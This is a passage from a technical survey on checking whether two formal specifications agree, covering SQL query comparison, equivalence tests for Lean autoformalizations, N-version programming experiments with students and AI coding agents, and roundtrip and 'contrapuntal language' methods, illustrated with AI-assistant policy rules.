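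With the unchecked constraints, the search finds nothing. Incomes in the example database run from 8,110 to 12,541, so the miner adds

$$8110 \le a \le 12541$$

and no value of $a$ can satisfy both this range and $a = 8000$. The language model's check restores the difference by widening the range.

The official test had missed this difference for the same reason. No district in the example data has an income of exactly 8,000 dollars, so the queries return the same results there. Mining turned this gap into an axiom. Every unchecked constraint holds in the example database by construction, so each one added moves the search closer to a test on that database alone.

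Checking the constraints discarded more than two thirds of them but lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.65 points, or about ten questions for Alpha-SQL. Tremante and colleagues suggest that most mined constraints make counterexamples more realistic without eliminating them. The small average effect is of little help to someone who needs to find a particular disagreement.

Ranges can also come from the queries. Yang and colleagues allow numbers from 0 to 100 by default, but if the queries contain positive constants, the range runs from 0 to twice the largest of them. For the income question, this would give 0 to 18,000, which includes both boundaries. This rule can still allow impossible values, such as an age of 180 when a query asks about people over 90. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a generator that deliberately changes values at the boundaries of a query's constants, such as the 2 in "at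 least 2".

For constraint specifications, this drawback is usually worth accepting. Suppose A forbids payments of 10,000 dollars or more and B forbids payments above 10,000 dollars. They disagree about a payment of exactly 10,000 dollars, which may never have occurred. If the largest past payment was 8,500 dollars, a range mined from past payments would hide this disagreement and any other about payments above 8,500 dollars. Authors write limits mainly for events that are rare or have not happened yet, so records of normal operation are a worse source of background axioms for specifications than for queries. Any mined range should at least include every threshold that appears in either specification.

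### Queries and constraint specifications

*SeQLean* (2026), which describes a system that compares queries with computer-checked proofs, says that a counterexample proves at least one query incorrect. That is true when the question has a single meaning. In the Behçet's disease case, both queries are defensible, and the counterexample shows only that the question needs clearer wording. Two specifications can also differ because their writers want different things. For example, a compliance team and an engineering team may want different limits. This is rare in BIRD, where the person and the system were trying to answer the same sentence.

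BIRD also labels one of the two versions correct before comparing them. Specifications by two teams usually have equal standing, and if one is official, the BIRD results are a reason not to assume that the mistake is in the other. However, the official specification's author can often be asked what it was meant to do, while most BIRD users cannot ask its annotators.

A query returns a table, so researchers have to decide which differences between tables matter. SpotIt compares sets of rows, so it ignores row order and repeated rows. *ABISS* (2026) also ignores the names and order of columns and accepts extra columns that do not change the answer. This choice can determine whether two queries disagree. In one of SpotIt's examples of an ambiguous question, the reference query removes repeated values and the system's query keeps them, a difference that the paper's definition of equal results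 ignores.

This kind of artifact is less likely with verdicts such as "permitted" and "forbidden", but anyone comparing two specifications still has to decide whether "no rule applies" counts as "permitted". Missing information causes the same problem in both settings, since a NULL in a database corresponds to a message that nobody has classified.

Most BIRD queries are short and concern the database at a single moment. A specification may contain hundreds of rules with exceptions and priorities, and it may restrict sequences of actions. The search would then limit the number of steps instead of the number of rows. A search limited to five steps could not find a disagreement about whether an assistant must stop after its tenth message or its eleventh.

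Small databases have a practical advantage, however, because language models can answer questions about them more accurately. Yang and colleagues gave language models databases with at most five rows per table and asked them the original English questions, without showing them any SQL. The best model answered 83% of the BIRD questions correctly. Their tool compared such answers with the query results. In a sample of BIRD's training data, it detected 207 of 272 faulty reference queries and wrongly flagged 28 of 228 correct ones. On a company database with 99 tables, accuracy was only 42%, and it fell to 17.5% when the tables had 100 rows.

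A specification's author can answer the same kind of question without reading either formal version. The author looks at one message, its recipient and the approvals on file, and says whether the assistant may send the message. This answer is most useful if the author gives it before learning which specification forbids the message.

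## Mathematical statements formalized more than once

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. Mathematicians who use one also share a vocabulary, but it is far larger than a database schema and often has several terms for one idea. Lean is one of the most widely used proof assistants, and most of its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

A proof assistant guarantees that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Researchers who train language models to translate theorems into Lean therefore compare each model's statement with a person's. This is much like comparing two constraint specifications.

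### One theorem in two versions

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, give two formal versions of a theorem about finite groups. The theorem is that a group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. With the variables renamed and the shared part written once, the versions are:

```
variable {H : Type*} [Group H] [Fintype H]

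theorem evenA (size : Even (Fintype.card H)) :
    ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹

theorem evenB (size : Fintype.card H % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x = x⁻¹
```

The first line declares a finite group `H`. In each theorem, the hypothesis is in round brackets and the conclusion follows. Only the hypotheses differ. Mathlib defines `Even n` as n = r + r for some r, while `n % 2 = 0` means that dividing n by 2 leaves no remainder. Mathlib also contains a theorem that these conditions are equivalent, and that theorem can serve as a bridge axiom.

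Authors can also choose different types for the same variable. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two versions of the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 if n is odd, one for natural numbers and one for all integers. The paper treats these as different claims because the second also covers negative numbers. Many mathematicians would probably disagree, since n and −n have the same square.

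Independent authors make many such choices in a single statement. For *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) used PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems formalized independently in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Of the problems formalized in both Lean and Isabelle, 63% have a different number of numerals in the two statements. Such statements can still agree. For example, Lean's usual range of 90 numbers runs from 0 to 89, so an author who needs 1 to 90 may write `n + 1` where someone else writes `n`.

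A solver cannot directly compare a Lean statement with an Isabelle one. Amster and colleagues instead compare each formal statement with the English problem. One language model translates the formal statement into English, and another compares the translation with the problem. The first model is not given the problem, because a model that has just been given "sort a list" tends to interpret the formal text as describing sorting.

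The test used 3,234 pairs, which also included program contracts in the language Dafny. Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 contained harmless rewrites, so a judge could not do well only by noticing that a statement had been edited. The score averages the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of faulty pairs rejected. It ranged from 87.9 to 93.1% across the four languages, compared with 83.0 to 88.9% for a single model that saw both texts and a list of harmless rewrites.

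The method still rejected 8% to 22% of the faithful statements, depending on the language. On Lean, it caught fewer faulty statements than the single model did (88.4% against 95.9%). It could compare specifications written in incompatible languages, but the result would then depend on two translations into English.

### How much mathematics may the checker use?

When both statements are in the same language, the obvious test is to try to prove each from the other. In *Checking theorem equivalence*, a discussion among Lean users, Mishra (2023) asked whether this would work for judging a model's translations, and another user replied that "all true theorems are equivalent".

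In the solver test, if the background axioms $\Gamma$ can prove both $A$ and $B$, then $\Gamma \wedge (A \oplus B)$ can never be true, so the test counts the two theorems as equivalent whatever they are about. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Both now have proofs in Lean, so a checker can prove either one without using the other.

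A checker that can use only definitions makes the opposite error. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so it can reduce m + 0 to m by applying the definition. It cannot reduce 0 + m to m this way, because that requires a short proof by induction. The checker would therefore count two statements as different if their only difference was that one used 0 + m and the other used m.

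Any limit between these extremes is partly a matter of judgment. Min and colleagues illustrate this with the statement

$$\int_0^1 2x^3 \ln(x^2+1)\,dx > 0$$

Nobody would object to writing $1 + x^2$ for $x^2 + 1$. But most people would not accept "1/4 > 0" as a translation of the same statement, even though the integral equals 1/4. The two cases differ only in how much calculation the checker is allowed to do.

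Policies are less prone to this problem than theorems. A rule forbids some messages and allows others, so ordinary background facts usually leave some situations where two rules can differ. But suppose $\Gamma$ includes a full description of a company's current system, in which the assistant can't send anything outside the company. A rule that external messages with personal data need approval is then equivalent to a ban on external attachments, because neither rule ever applies. This result is correct for the current system, but it doesn't show whether the rules would still agree if the company later allowed external mail.

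### BEq and BEq+

Liu and colleagues sought a compromise by limiting the methods of proof. Their test, BEq, tries to prove each statement while assuming the other. It first calls `exact?`, a Lean command that searches the library for a way to finish the proof. If that fails, a language model suggests proofs using only eleven basic commands, and a proof counts only if it uses the assumed statement. For the theorem about groups, `exact?` can find the fact that a number with no remainder when divided by 2 is even, which allows `evenB` to be proved from `evenA`.

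*Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2024) introduced BEq+, which replaces the language model with a fixed series of strategies. It begins with a version of `exact?` restricted to the other statement, because searching the full library could make unrelated true theorems count as equivalent. If this fails, it tries to match the two conclusions and derive the hypotheses needed, or to add the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate step. It then uses automatic commands for logic and algebra to try to fill the gaps.

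| | BEq | BEq+ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 200 | 3,752 |
| What people compared | two formal statements | a formal statement and the English text |
| Pairs they judged equivalent | 70 | 1,142 |
| Precision | 100% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 72.9% | 48.3% |

Precision and recall here are measured against human judgments. For BEq, experts in mathematics and formal verification labelled statements written by two language models. By comparison, a check that allowed only definitions identified eight of the 70 equivalent pairs, a recall of 11.4%.

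The table doesn't show that BEq is better than BEq+, because the two were tested on different pairs and against different human judgments. A translation can be faithful to the English text without being equivalent to the reference, for instance if the reference is more general. BEq+ then counts as wrong for rejecting it.

BEq+ also ranks translation systems well, despite missing half the equivalent pairs. Its ranking of 65 combinations of model and method agreed closely with a ranking by human judgment (a Kendall correlation of 0.872). This helps in choosing a translation system but is less useful when there are only two specifications to compare.

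*ITPEval* (2026) notes that a failed BEq check means only that a restricted search found no proof, and is not a counterexample. Accepted pairs can also mislead if the reference is wrong, as in the database research. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 human-written references in ProofNet, the collection both evaluations were based on.

### When unrelated theorems pass

Even with limited commands, a checker can sometimes prove the second statement without using the first. Min and colleagues give the example of n × 1 = n and n + 0 = n, which BEq+ can accept as equivalent because its automatic commands can prove each one separately.

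A pair in *SemantEq*, by Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), shows this with a harder theorem. The reference theorem is that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside disjoint open sets. The candidate concludes only that two closed sets with an empty intersection are disjoint, which is true by definition. To derive the reference from the candidate, BEq+ adds the fact that the sets are disjoint and then applies a library theorem that already contains the result. The finished proof never uses the candidate, although the script names it.

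Yu and colleagues tested this weakness with 50 pairs of unrelated but provable statements. BEq+ accepted 94 to 96% of them, depending on which prover it used. On 2,236 ordinary pairs that people had labelled non-equivalent, it wrongly accepted two with its original strategies and 16 with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna as the prover. The better prover made the test less accurate on these pairs because it could prove more statements without using the other statement in the pair.

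The same weakness can hide the fact that one statement is stronger than the other. *AIProver* (2026) points out that if the automatic commands can prove a general theorem alone, any statement counts as implying it, so BEq+ accepts a special case as equivalent to the theorem. AIProver's own test reports each direction of implication separately, so if only one proof succeeds, the result shows that one statement is stronger.

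### The best measures of 2026

Li and colleagues restrict what a proof may do rather than which commands it may use. Their relation, SemantEq, holds only if each statement can be turned into the other through a chain of the following steps.

- Rearrangement changes the logical form without adding or removing anything, for instance by swapping the parts of an "and".
- Bridge rewriting replaces an expression using an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, such as the one that links `Even` to remainders.
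- A change of variables moves a statement to another type or a special case.
- Weakening drops part of a claim or adds a hypothesis.

The last two can lose information, so SemantEq requires a chain in each direction. A chain cannot prove the target from scratch, but an unusual library equation can still connect statements that most people would call different, so the programs also check that every part of a proof depends on the assumed statement.

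The researchers compared three methods on 407 equivalent pairs and 104 non-equivalent ones.

| Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | Non-equivalent pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 245 (60.2%) | 2 |
| SemantEq, automatic search | 266 (65.4%) | 0 |
| SemantEq, check of proofs by a language model | 330 (81.1%) | 0 |

In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and a program accepted or rejected them. The program is essential because, when the model was free to prove the statements in any way, it produced valid proofs in both directions for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs.

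The two zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the original annotators had labelled almost all of the 104 pairs equivalent, and the researchers reviewed 88 of the pairs because their own programs had not accepted them. The 832 pairs that the annotators had labelled non-equivalent are better evidence. The automatic search accepted none of these and BEq+ accepted eight, but the researchers did not run the language model on them.

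Yu and colleagues instead compare hypotheses with hypotheses and conclusions with conclusions. Their program, ACE, labels each pair "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "inconclusive". It labeled none of the 50 unrelated pairs equivalent. However, of 787 pairs that the original annotators judged equivalent and a later audit confirmed, it labeled only 56.5 to 58.6% equivalent and about 32% inequivalent. One reason is that ACE requires both statements to have the same logical structure. Under this requirement, "if a message is external, someone has approved it" differs from "if nobody has approved a message, it is not external", although both allow exactly the same messages.

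The audit behind those 787 pairs disputed another 340 that the original annotators had judged equivalent. Human judgment is therefore an uncertain standard for evaluating these methods, and some of their apparent errors come from different ideas of equivalence.

*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) checks each translation against a set of auxiliary theorems instead of one reference. A language model drafts the theorems for each problem, and experts review them. A translation passes if it implies each theorem and the theorems together imply it. The verdicts agreed with expert judgments in 98.8% of cases, the highest figure reported for any of these methods, though the methods were tested on different data. However, every new problem needs its own theorems. SemantEq seems the better choice when there is one trusted reference, and SHADOWBENCH when experts can prepare several tests of what a statement should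 imply.

Language models can also judge equivalence directly. In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026), two model judges often disagreed about whether a statement matched the English text but almost always agreed about whether it matched the project's own formal statement. Scores on the second question are therefore more reliable, but both judges could still make the same mistake.

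### A condition in a type or in a conclusion

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how strict SemantEq is. The task is to find all functions on the positive real numbers that satisfy an equation and approach zero, and the only solution is f(x) = 1/x. In the reference, the function's type restricts its inputs and outputs to positive numbers. The candidate allows any real-valued function and states that f is the solution if and only if it meets a set of conditions, to which it adds "f is positive".

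The candidate's conclusion therefore also includes the claim that 1/x is positive for positive x. This is true and easy to prove, but it is not in the reference's conclusion. Li and colleagues first labelled the pair equivalent, then changed the label after their program kept rejecting the proofs. When they moved positivity from the conclusion to a hypothesis, the program accepted the pair.

It can make sense for a mathematical library to keep such statements apart, but a search for divergences between policies needs a different standard. Suppose one team's payment type excludes negative amounts and another team has a rule against them. The difference is an artifact if both systems block the same payments, but it is real if only one team's software enforces its limit.

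### Contradictory specifications

A contradiction implies everything, so any two self-contradictory statements are logically equivalent. Li and colleagues give as an example "some natural number is both even and not even" and "some real number is both zero and not zero". They also tested four pairs of theorems with contradictory hypotheses, which held only because they never applied to anything. BEq+ accepted all four pairs as equivalent, while SemantEq accepted none.

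Two policies can be equivalent only because both forbid everything, and no one may notice. Suppose policy A allows a message only if it is encrypted and the company's scanner can read it, but the scanner can't read encrypted messages. Policy B allows a message only if it is anonymous and names its sender. Both forbid every message, so a search for a message they treat differently finds none, even though A was written for security and B for privacy.

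Running the solver on $M \wedge \Gamma$ alone doesn't detect this, because the mapping and background axioms are consistent. Each specification needs two further checks:

$$M \wedge \Gamma \wedge \neg F_A \qquad\qquad M \wedge \Gamma \wedge F_A$$

A forbids everything if the solver returns UNSAT for the left formula, and nothing if it returns UNSAT for the right one, as in the example of the assistant that could not send external messages. A long policy may be contradictory for only one kind of action, so the checks are worth repeating for each kind. Amster and colleagues similarly discarded a rewritten Dafny contract if Dafny could prove that its required result was impossible, because the proof of equivalence would then mean nothing.

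### The same solver verdict with different meanings

Another mistake is to treat two formalizations as equivalent because a solver gives the same answer for each. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which a translation reverses a "greater than" sign. The reversed and correct versions have different meanings, but both are satisfiable, so the solver returns SAT for each. The formulas x > 5 and x < 5 are a simple example.

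The researchers label a translation unfaithful if it gets the same verdict as a reference but fails a solver test of equivalence with it. Of 950 translations by language models, 260 were unfaithful by this definition. The verdict alone can't identify them, because if a faithful and an unfaithful translation both return SAT, any score based only on that answer will be the same for both.

Some of the 260 may be encoding artifacts, because a translation can fail the test by using an incompatible vocabulary or by including a correct detail that the reference leaves out. The definition also treats all unsatisfiable formulas as equivalent, so if the reference and a translation both return UNSAT, the translation counts as faithful even if it is about something else.

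Singh and colleagues trained a language model to recognise unfaithful translations without a reference translation. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it would score the faithful one higher about 96% of the time. A round-trip check like the one Amrollahi and colleagues used on Texas law did little better than chance on a related set of 488 translations.

A divergence search would find a value, such as x = 6, on which the two formulas above disagree. If two teams report only that their specifications are each consistent, or that both passed the same safety check, nobody has yet compared the specifications with each other.

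## Shared terms and the independence of separate versions

Some organisations write a specification twice so that they can check each version against the other. If the versions agree, that is evidence that both are correct, but only if the two authors would not have made the same mistake.

Suppose two authors each get one rule in five wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right about 64% of the rules and both wrong about 4%. If a quarter of these double mistakes are identical, the authors agree on 65% of the rules, and 64 out of every 65 agreed rules are correct. Now suppose that both authors misread the same fifth of the rules in the same way. They agree on everything, but only 80% of the agreed rules are correct, which is no better than one author working alone. If $r$ is the chance that both are right and $s$ the chance that both are wrong in the same way, then

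$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{r}{r+s}$$

A shared vocabulary prevents many false disagreements, but it can also increase $s$. If the shared list defines "external" as outside the company when management meant outside the project team, both versions will contain the mistake and a divergence search will not find it. The coders of the Copyright Act took this risk when they met to agree on their atoms.

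### N-version programming

Software engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one requirements document without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes systems that already used two versions. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. In railway signalling around Gothenburg, the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed.

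Supporters also argued that a second version reduces the work of testing. Engineers could run both versions on a huge number of inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the two matched, without working out the right answers. Anyone who treats a divergence search that finds nothing as evidence of correctness makes the same assumption.

A few projects duplicated the specification as well as the program. According to Knight and Leveson, Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically that they were consistent before programming began. Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all of them. Knight and Leveson call this independence "syntactic only", because someone who misunderstands a requirement can repeat the misunderstanding in every language. Kelly and Avizienis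 found 21 related faults in their experiment, though they had not designed it to test independence.

The teams can't work in complete isolation, because a voter can compare their programs' outputs only if they have the same form. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes rules that keep teams apart and protocols for the communication they need. The requirements document usually sets cross-check points, where every version must output certain variables in a fixed format. More cross-check points make it easier to find where two versions diverge, but they also make the versions less independent, because they give every team the same outline of the solution.

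### The test of independence

Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification listed 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Each program had to return 241 true-or-false values, the last of which was the launch decision. The other 240 were intermediate results that the specification prescribed. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests.

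The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, let $p_i$ be the failure rate of program $i$. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails and that exactly one fails are

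$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i) \qquad\qquad P_1 = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\,P_0$$

and the probability of a joint failure is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the published failure rates, this gives about 127 joint failures in a million inputs. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this problem.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred at both universities. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. One common fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a line. They do if the angle calculated at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another 37 times, because the code around the mistake differed. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

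Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification with 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the initial 200 tests.

| | 1986 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 27 students | AI coding agents |
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
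| Languages | Pascal | Pascal, Python, Rust |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | about 127 | about 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

Changing the programming language did little to prevent shared mistakes. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had at least one failure, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 pairs from different coding tools. The models behind these tools were probably trained on much of the same text, so using models from different companies doesn't make the programs independent.

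Most of the failures had one cause. Two of the 15 conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

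Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found an average of 131 majority failures per group, compared with 387 failures per single program. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group failed on more than 419, which is also the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages. A majority vote can override an unusual mistake, but not one that most of the group shares. With only two specifications there is no majority, so comparing them can reveal an unusual mistake but not which version contains it.

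### Acceptable versions that disagree

Two independent versions can also disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that this can happen whenever programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision.

Suppose two versions of a policy both require approval for payments of 10,000 dollars or more. An AI agent is about to pay three invoices of 3,086.42 euros each in a single transfer, at a rate of 1.08 dollars per euro.

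| Version | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | add the invoices, convert, then round | 10,000.0008, rounded to 10,000.00 | approval required |
| B | convert and round each invoice, then add | 3 × 3,333.33 = 9,999.99 | no approval required |

Both methods are reasonable, and their amounts differ by one cent. But the amounts fall on different sides of the threshold, so the verdicts are opposite.

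A tolerance only moves the disagreement to a different amount. If the policy treats any amount of at least 9,999.95 as having reached the threshold, both versions require approval for this transfer, but they can still disagree about a transfer that one calculates as 9,999.95 and the other as 9,999.94. Rounding to whole dollars has the same problem, because 9,999.50 becomes 10,000 and 9,999.49 becomes 9,999.

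No other method of adjusting the numbers separately can solve the problem either. Suppose an adjustment always gave the same result for two amounts one cent apart. It would treat 9,999.98 and 9,999.99 alike, then 9,999.99 and 10,000.00, and so on until every amount had the same result and the threshold was useless. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation*, gives the general theorem that nobody can guarantee that versions will make the same decision without communicating, and attributes it to Brilliant and colleagues.

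With three versions and one threshold, at least two versions agree and the voter can use their result. A second threshold can remove that majority. Suppose a third version, C, also calculates 9,999.99. B and C then apply another rule, which delays a payment if the day's total has reached 50,000 dollars. If B calculates a total of 50,000.00 and C calculates 49,999.99, A requests approval, B delays the payment and C pays immediately.

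The damage depends on whether the system stores past decisions. The textbook chapter points out that if each decision uses only current inputs, the disagreement soon passes as the inputs change. It can last indefinitely if the system stores the decision and never reconsiders it. An agent might permanently block a supplier after an unapproved payment of 10,000 dollars or more. A one-cent difference would then leave the supplier blocked in one version but not the other, and the two would disagree about every later invoice. Where decisions are revised, Brilliant and colleagues suggest that each version signal the voter when a comparison was too close to trust, so that the voter ignores that version's result for the time being.

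A divergence search can miss this problem, because solvers usually treat amounts as exact numbers. If the mapping equates the two versions' dollar amounts, the solver finds no counterexample, even though the running systems would handle the transfer differently. The search does return the transfer if the mapping allows the amounts to differ by a cent. The specification writers can prevent the disagreement by agreeing on a calculation, such as "convert the total, then round once", but the two versions then share one more definition and any mistake in it.

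Knight and Leveson accepted such a compromise. In an earlier experiment with the same problem, differences in the order of calculation had made correct programs look faulty. They therefore gave all the students one function for comparing numbers with limited precision. This didn't prevent every such disagreement. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. If the function keeps six significant digits, it can distinguish an angle of 0.0005 radians from zero, but the cosines of both angles round to 1.00000.

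Knight and Leveson blamed this fault on the students' poor understanding of numerical analysis. Ron and colleagues found a similar case, in which the reference program measured the angle between two lines and some AI-written programs measured the rest of the full circle. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function's tolerance depends on the size of the numbers, so their results can differ. Ron and colleagues blamed an ambiguity in the specification. Their explanation seems fairer for the angles, because a mathematically equivalent test counts as wrong only if the reference program's method is part of the requirement.

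### Roundtrip verification: agreeing on terms first

Roundtrip verification, the method Amrollahi and colleagues used on Texas law, fixes the vocabulary before any translation starts. For each body of law, the researchers drafted types and predicates from a few pilot rules, had a language model extend the list to cover all the rules, and edited the result. Such a vocabulary can contain nearly 200 predicates.

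The editing guidelines address several of the mismatches from the first section. Each predicate should express a single concept, so translators can combine them as needed. Numerical limits belong in functions such as `speed`, which returns a vehicle's speed at a given time, not in predicate names. Vehicles of different kinds should share one type, with a separate label for the kind.

As described earlier, a solver compares a rule's first formalization with a second one made from an English translation of the first. Each of the three translation steps is a separate request with no memory of the others. If the two formulas aren't equivalent, a model decides which step first changed the meaning, corrects that step and repeats the later ones, for up to three rounds. The researchers tested this on 150 rules from the Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. The table gives the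 share of rules whose two formulas were equivalent at the end.

| Rules and model | No repair | Complete restarts | Diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Even with a fixed vocabulary, between a third and just over half of the rules failed at first. GPT-5.2 did worse with diagnosis than with restarts because it nearly always attributed failures to the first step. When Claude diagnosed the failures and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the success rates rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

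A procedure that revises formulas until they agree might produce agreement without improving accuracy. Before repair, the researchers' separate language-model check for changes in meaning flagged a serious change in 39 of the 258 rules that had passed, or 15.1%. After diagnosis and repair, it flagged 57 of 378, also 15.1%. The repairs therefore added 120 passing rules without increasing the share flagged, although the check is unreliable on legal text. One of the researchers also read 14 rules that had passed and judged 13 of the formalizations faithful and one slightly wrong.

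The two formalizations are far from independent, however, because the second translator works from an English version of the first formula and never sees the law. Suppose the rule is "do not send confidential messages outside the company without approval", and the first formula leaves out approval. The English version then omits it too, as does a perfect second translation, so the solver reports that the formulas are equivalent. The English version also tends to repeat predicate names word for word, which gives the second translator the names to use.

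Roundtrip verification is therefore good at detecting vocabulary or formulas that are hard to express clearly, but it often misses mistakes in the first reading. In Amazon's policy checker, by contrast, several models each read the original answer, so an omission by one can show up as a disagreement.

### Contrapuntal languages: one model, two structures

Dai and colleagues have one model formalize a task in two different formal languages, to make its mistakes less likely to match. A program builds both languages from "seeds", which are candidate specifications that the model has already written for the task. It cuts each seed into pieces and turns the pieces into abbreviations. The model then writes new specifications in each language, and the method accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

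The two languages must be adequate and non-isomorphic. They are adequate if both can express the intended specification. They are non-isomorphic if no symbol-for-symbol replacement turns a correct specification in one language into a correct one in the other.

For example, take the rule "if a message is external, someone has approved it" and the faulty version "the message is external and someone has approved it". The first language might have the abbreviations `IfExternal(_)`, `ExternalAnd(_)` and `Approved`. The second might have `If(_,_)`, `And(_,_)`, `External` and `Approved`. The correct rule then has a different structure in each:

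```
Language 1:  IfExternal(Approved)
Language 2:  If(External, Approved)
```

The first expression has two parts and the second has three, so swapping symbols cannot turn one into the other. If the second language also had `ApprovedIf(_)`, someone could write the rule as `ApprovedIf(External)`. That has the same structure as the first expression, so the pair would no longer meet the second condition.

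Renaming terms adds no independence. If one language has `If(External, Approved)` and the other has `When(Outgoing, SignedOff)`, the model can write the second by copying the first and replacing the words, which also copies any mistake in the structure. Comparing the two then amounts to asking the same model the same question twice and counting matching answers. Knight and Leveson saw this weakness in three specifications written by one person, although Kelly and Avizienis's three languages may have differed in more than their words.

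Making the languages as different as possible doesn't work either, because it can prevent correct specifications from matching without keeping the same error out of both languages. One simple approach is to divide the seeds into two random halves and build a language from each. Dai and colleagues tried this on the list task from the first section, in which the model often wrongly allowed the answer −1. The first language produced no correct specifications and the second produced seven, so no correct pair could match. But an incorrect specification in the second language was equivalent to seven in the first, so the method accepted the mistake.

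Dai and colleagues' program therefore builds both languages from all the seeds and uses a solver to choose cuts that give every seed a different structure in each language. Since nobody knows the correct specification in advance, the seeds have to stand in for it. If none of them contains the right idea, guaranteeing that both languages can express every seed doesn't help much.

The specifications can be compared without a mapping between their terms, because both languages expand into SMT-LIB, where integers, lists and operations such as "less than" have fixed meanings. The specifications also use the same inputs and outputs, which come from the description of the program. The choice of language therefore changes how the model builds a specification but not what its basic terms mean.

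### How much did the second language help?

The researchers tested two small models on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the right outputs in the tests and rejected the outputs of every faulty program. They compared using a model's specifications directly, choosing the most common meaning among 30 attempts, and applying roundtrip verification.

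The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher on HumanEval+ and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench than with the strongest alternative. These are average relative increases, not percentage points. The table gives the underlying shares.

| Tasks and model | Strongest alternative | Contrapuntal languages |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-5.4 mini | 35.6% | 43.5% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash | 58.8% | 68.5% |
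| HumanEval+, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5.4 mini | 26.4% | 50.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning | 57.9% | 63.9% |

GPT-5.4 mini, whose share nearly doubled, accounts for much of the average on LiveCodeBench. Roundtrip verification did slightly better in the third row. Even with two languages, about two in five accepted specifications were wrong on average.

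The method also returned specifications for far fewer tasks, 29.8% in HumanEval+ and 8.8% in LiveCodeBench (about 15 of 175 for each model), compared with 64.6% and 52.0% for roundtrip verification. Correct seeds existed for only 39.2% and 13.0% of the tasks, so the more permissive methods must have accepted many wrong specifications. But the shares in the table are based on different sets of tasks, and part of the improvement may come from returning nothing for the difficult ones.

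A separate measurement tests independence more directly. Among pairs of wrong specifications, Dai and colleagues counted how many were wrong in the same way.

| | Both in plain SMT-LIB | One in each language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

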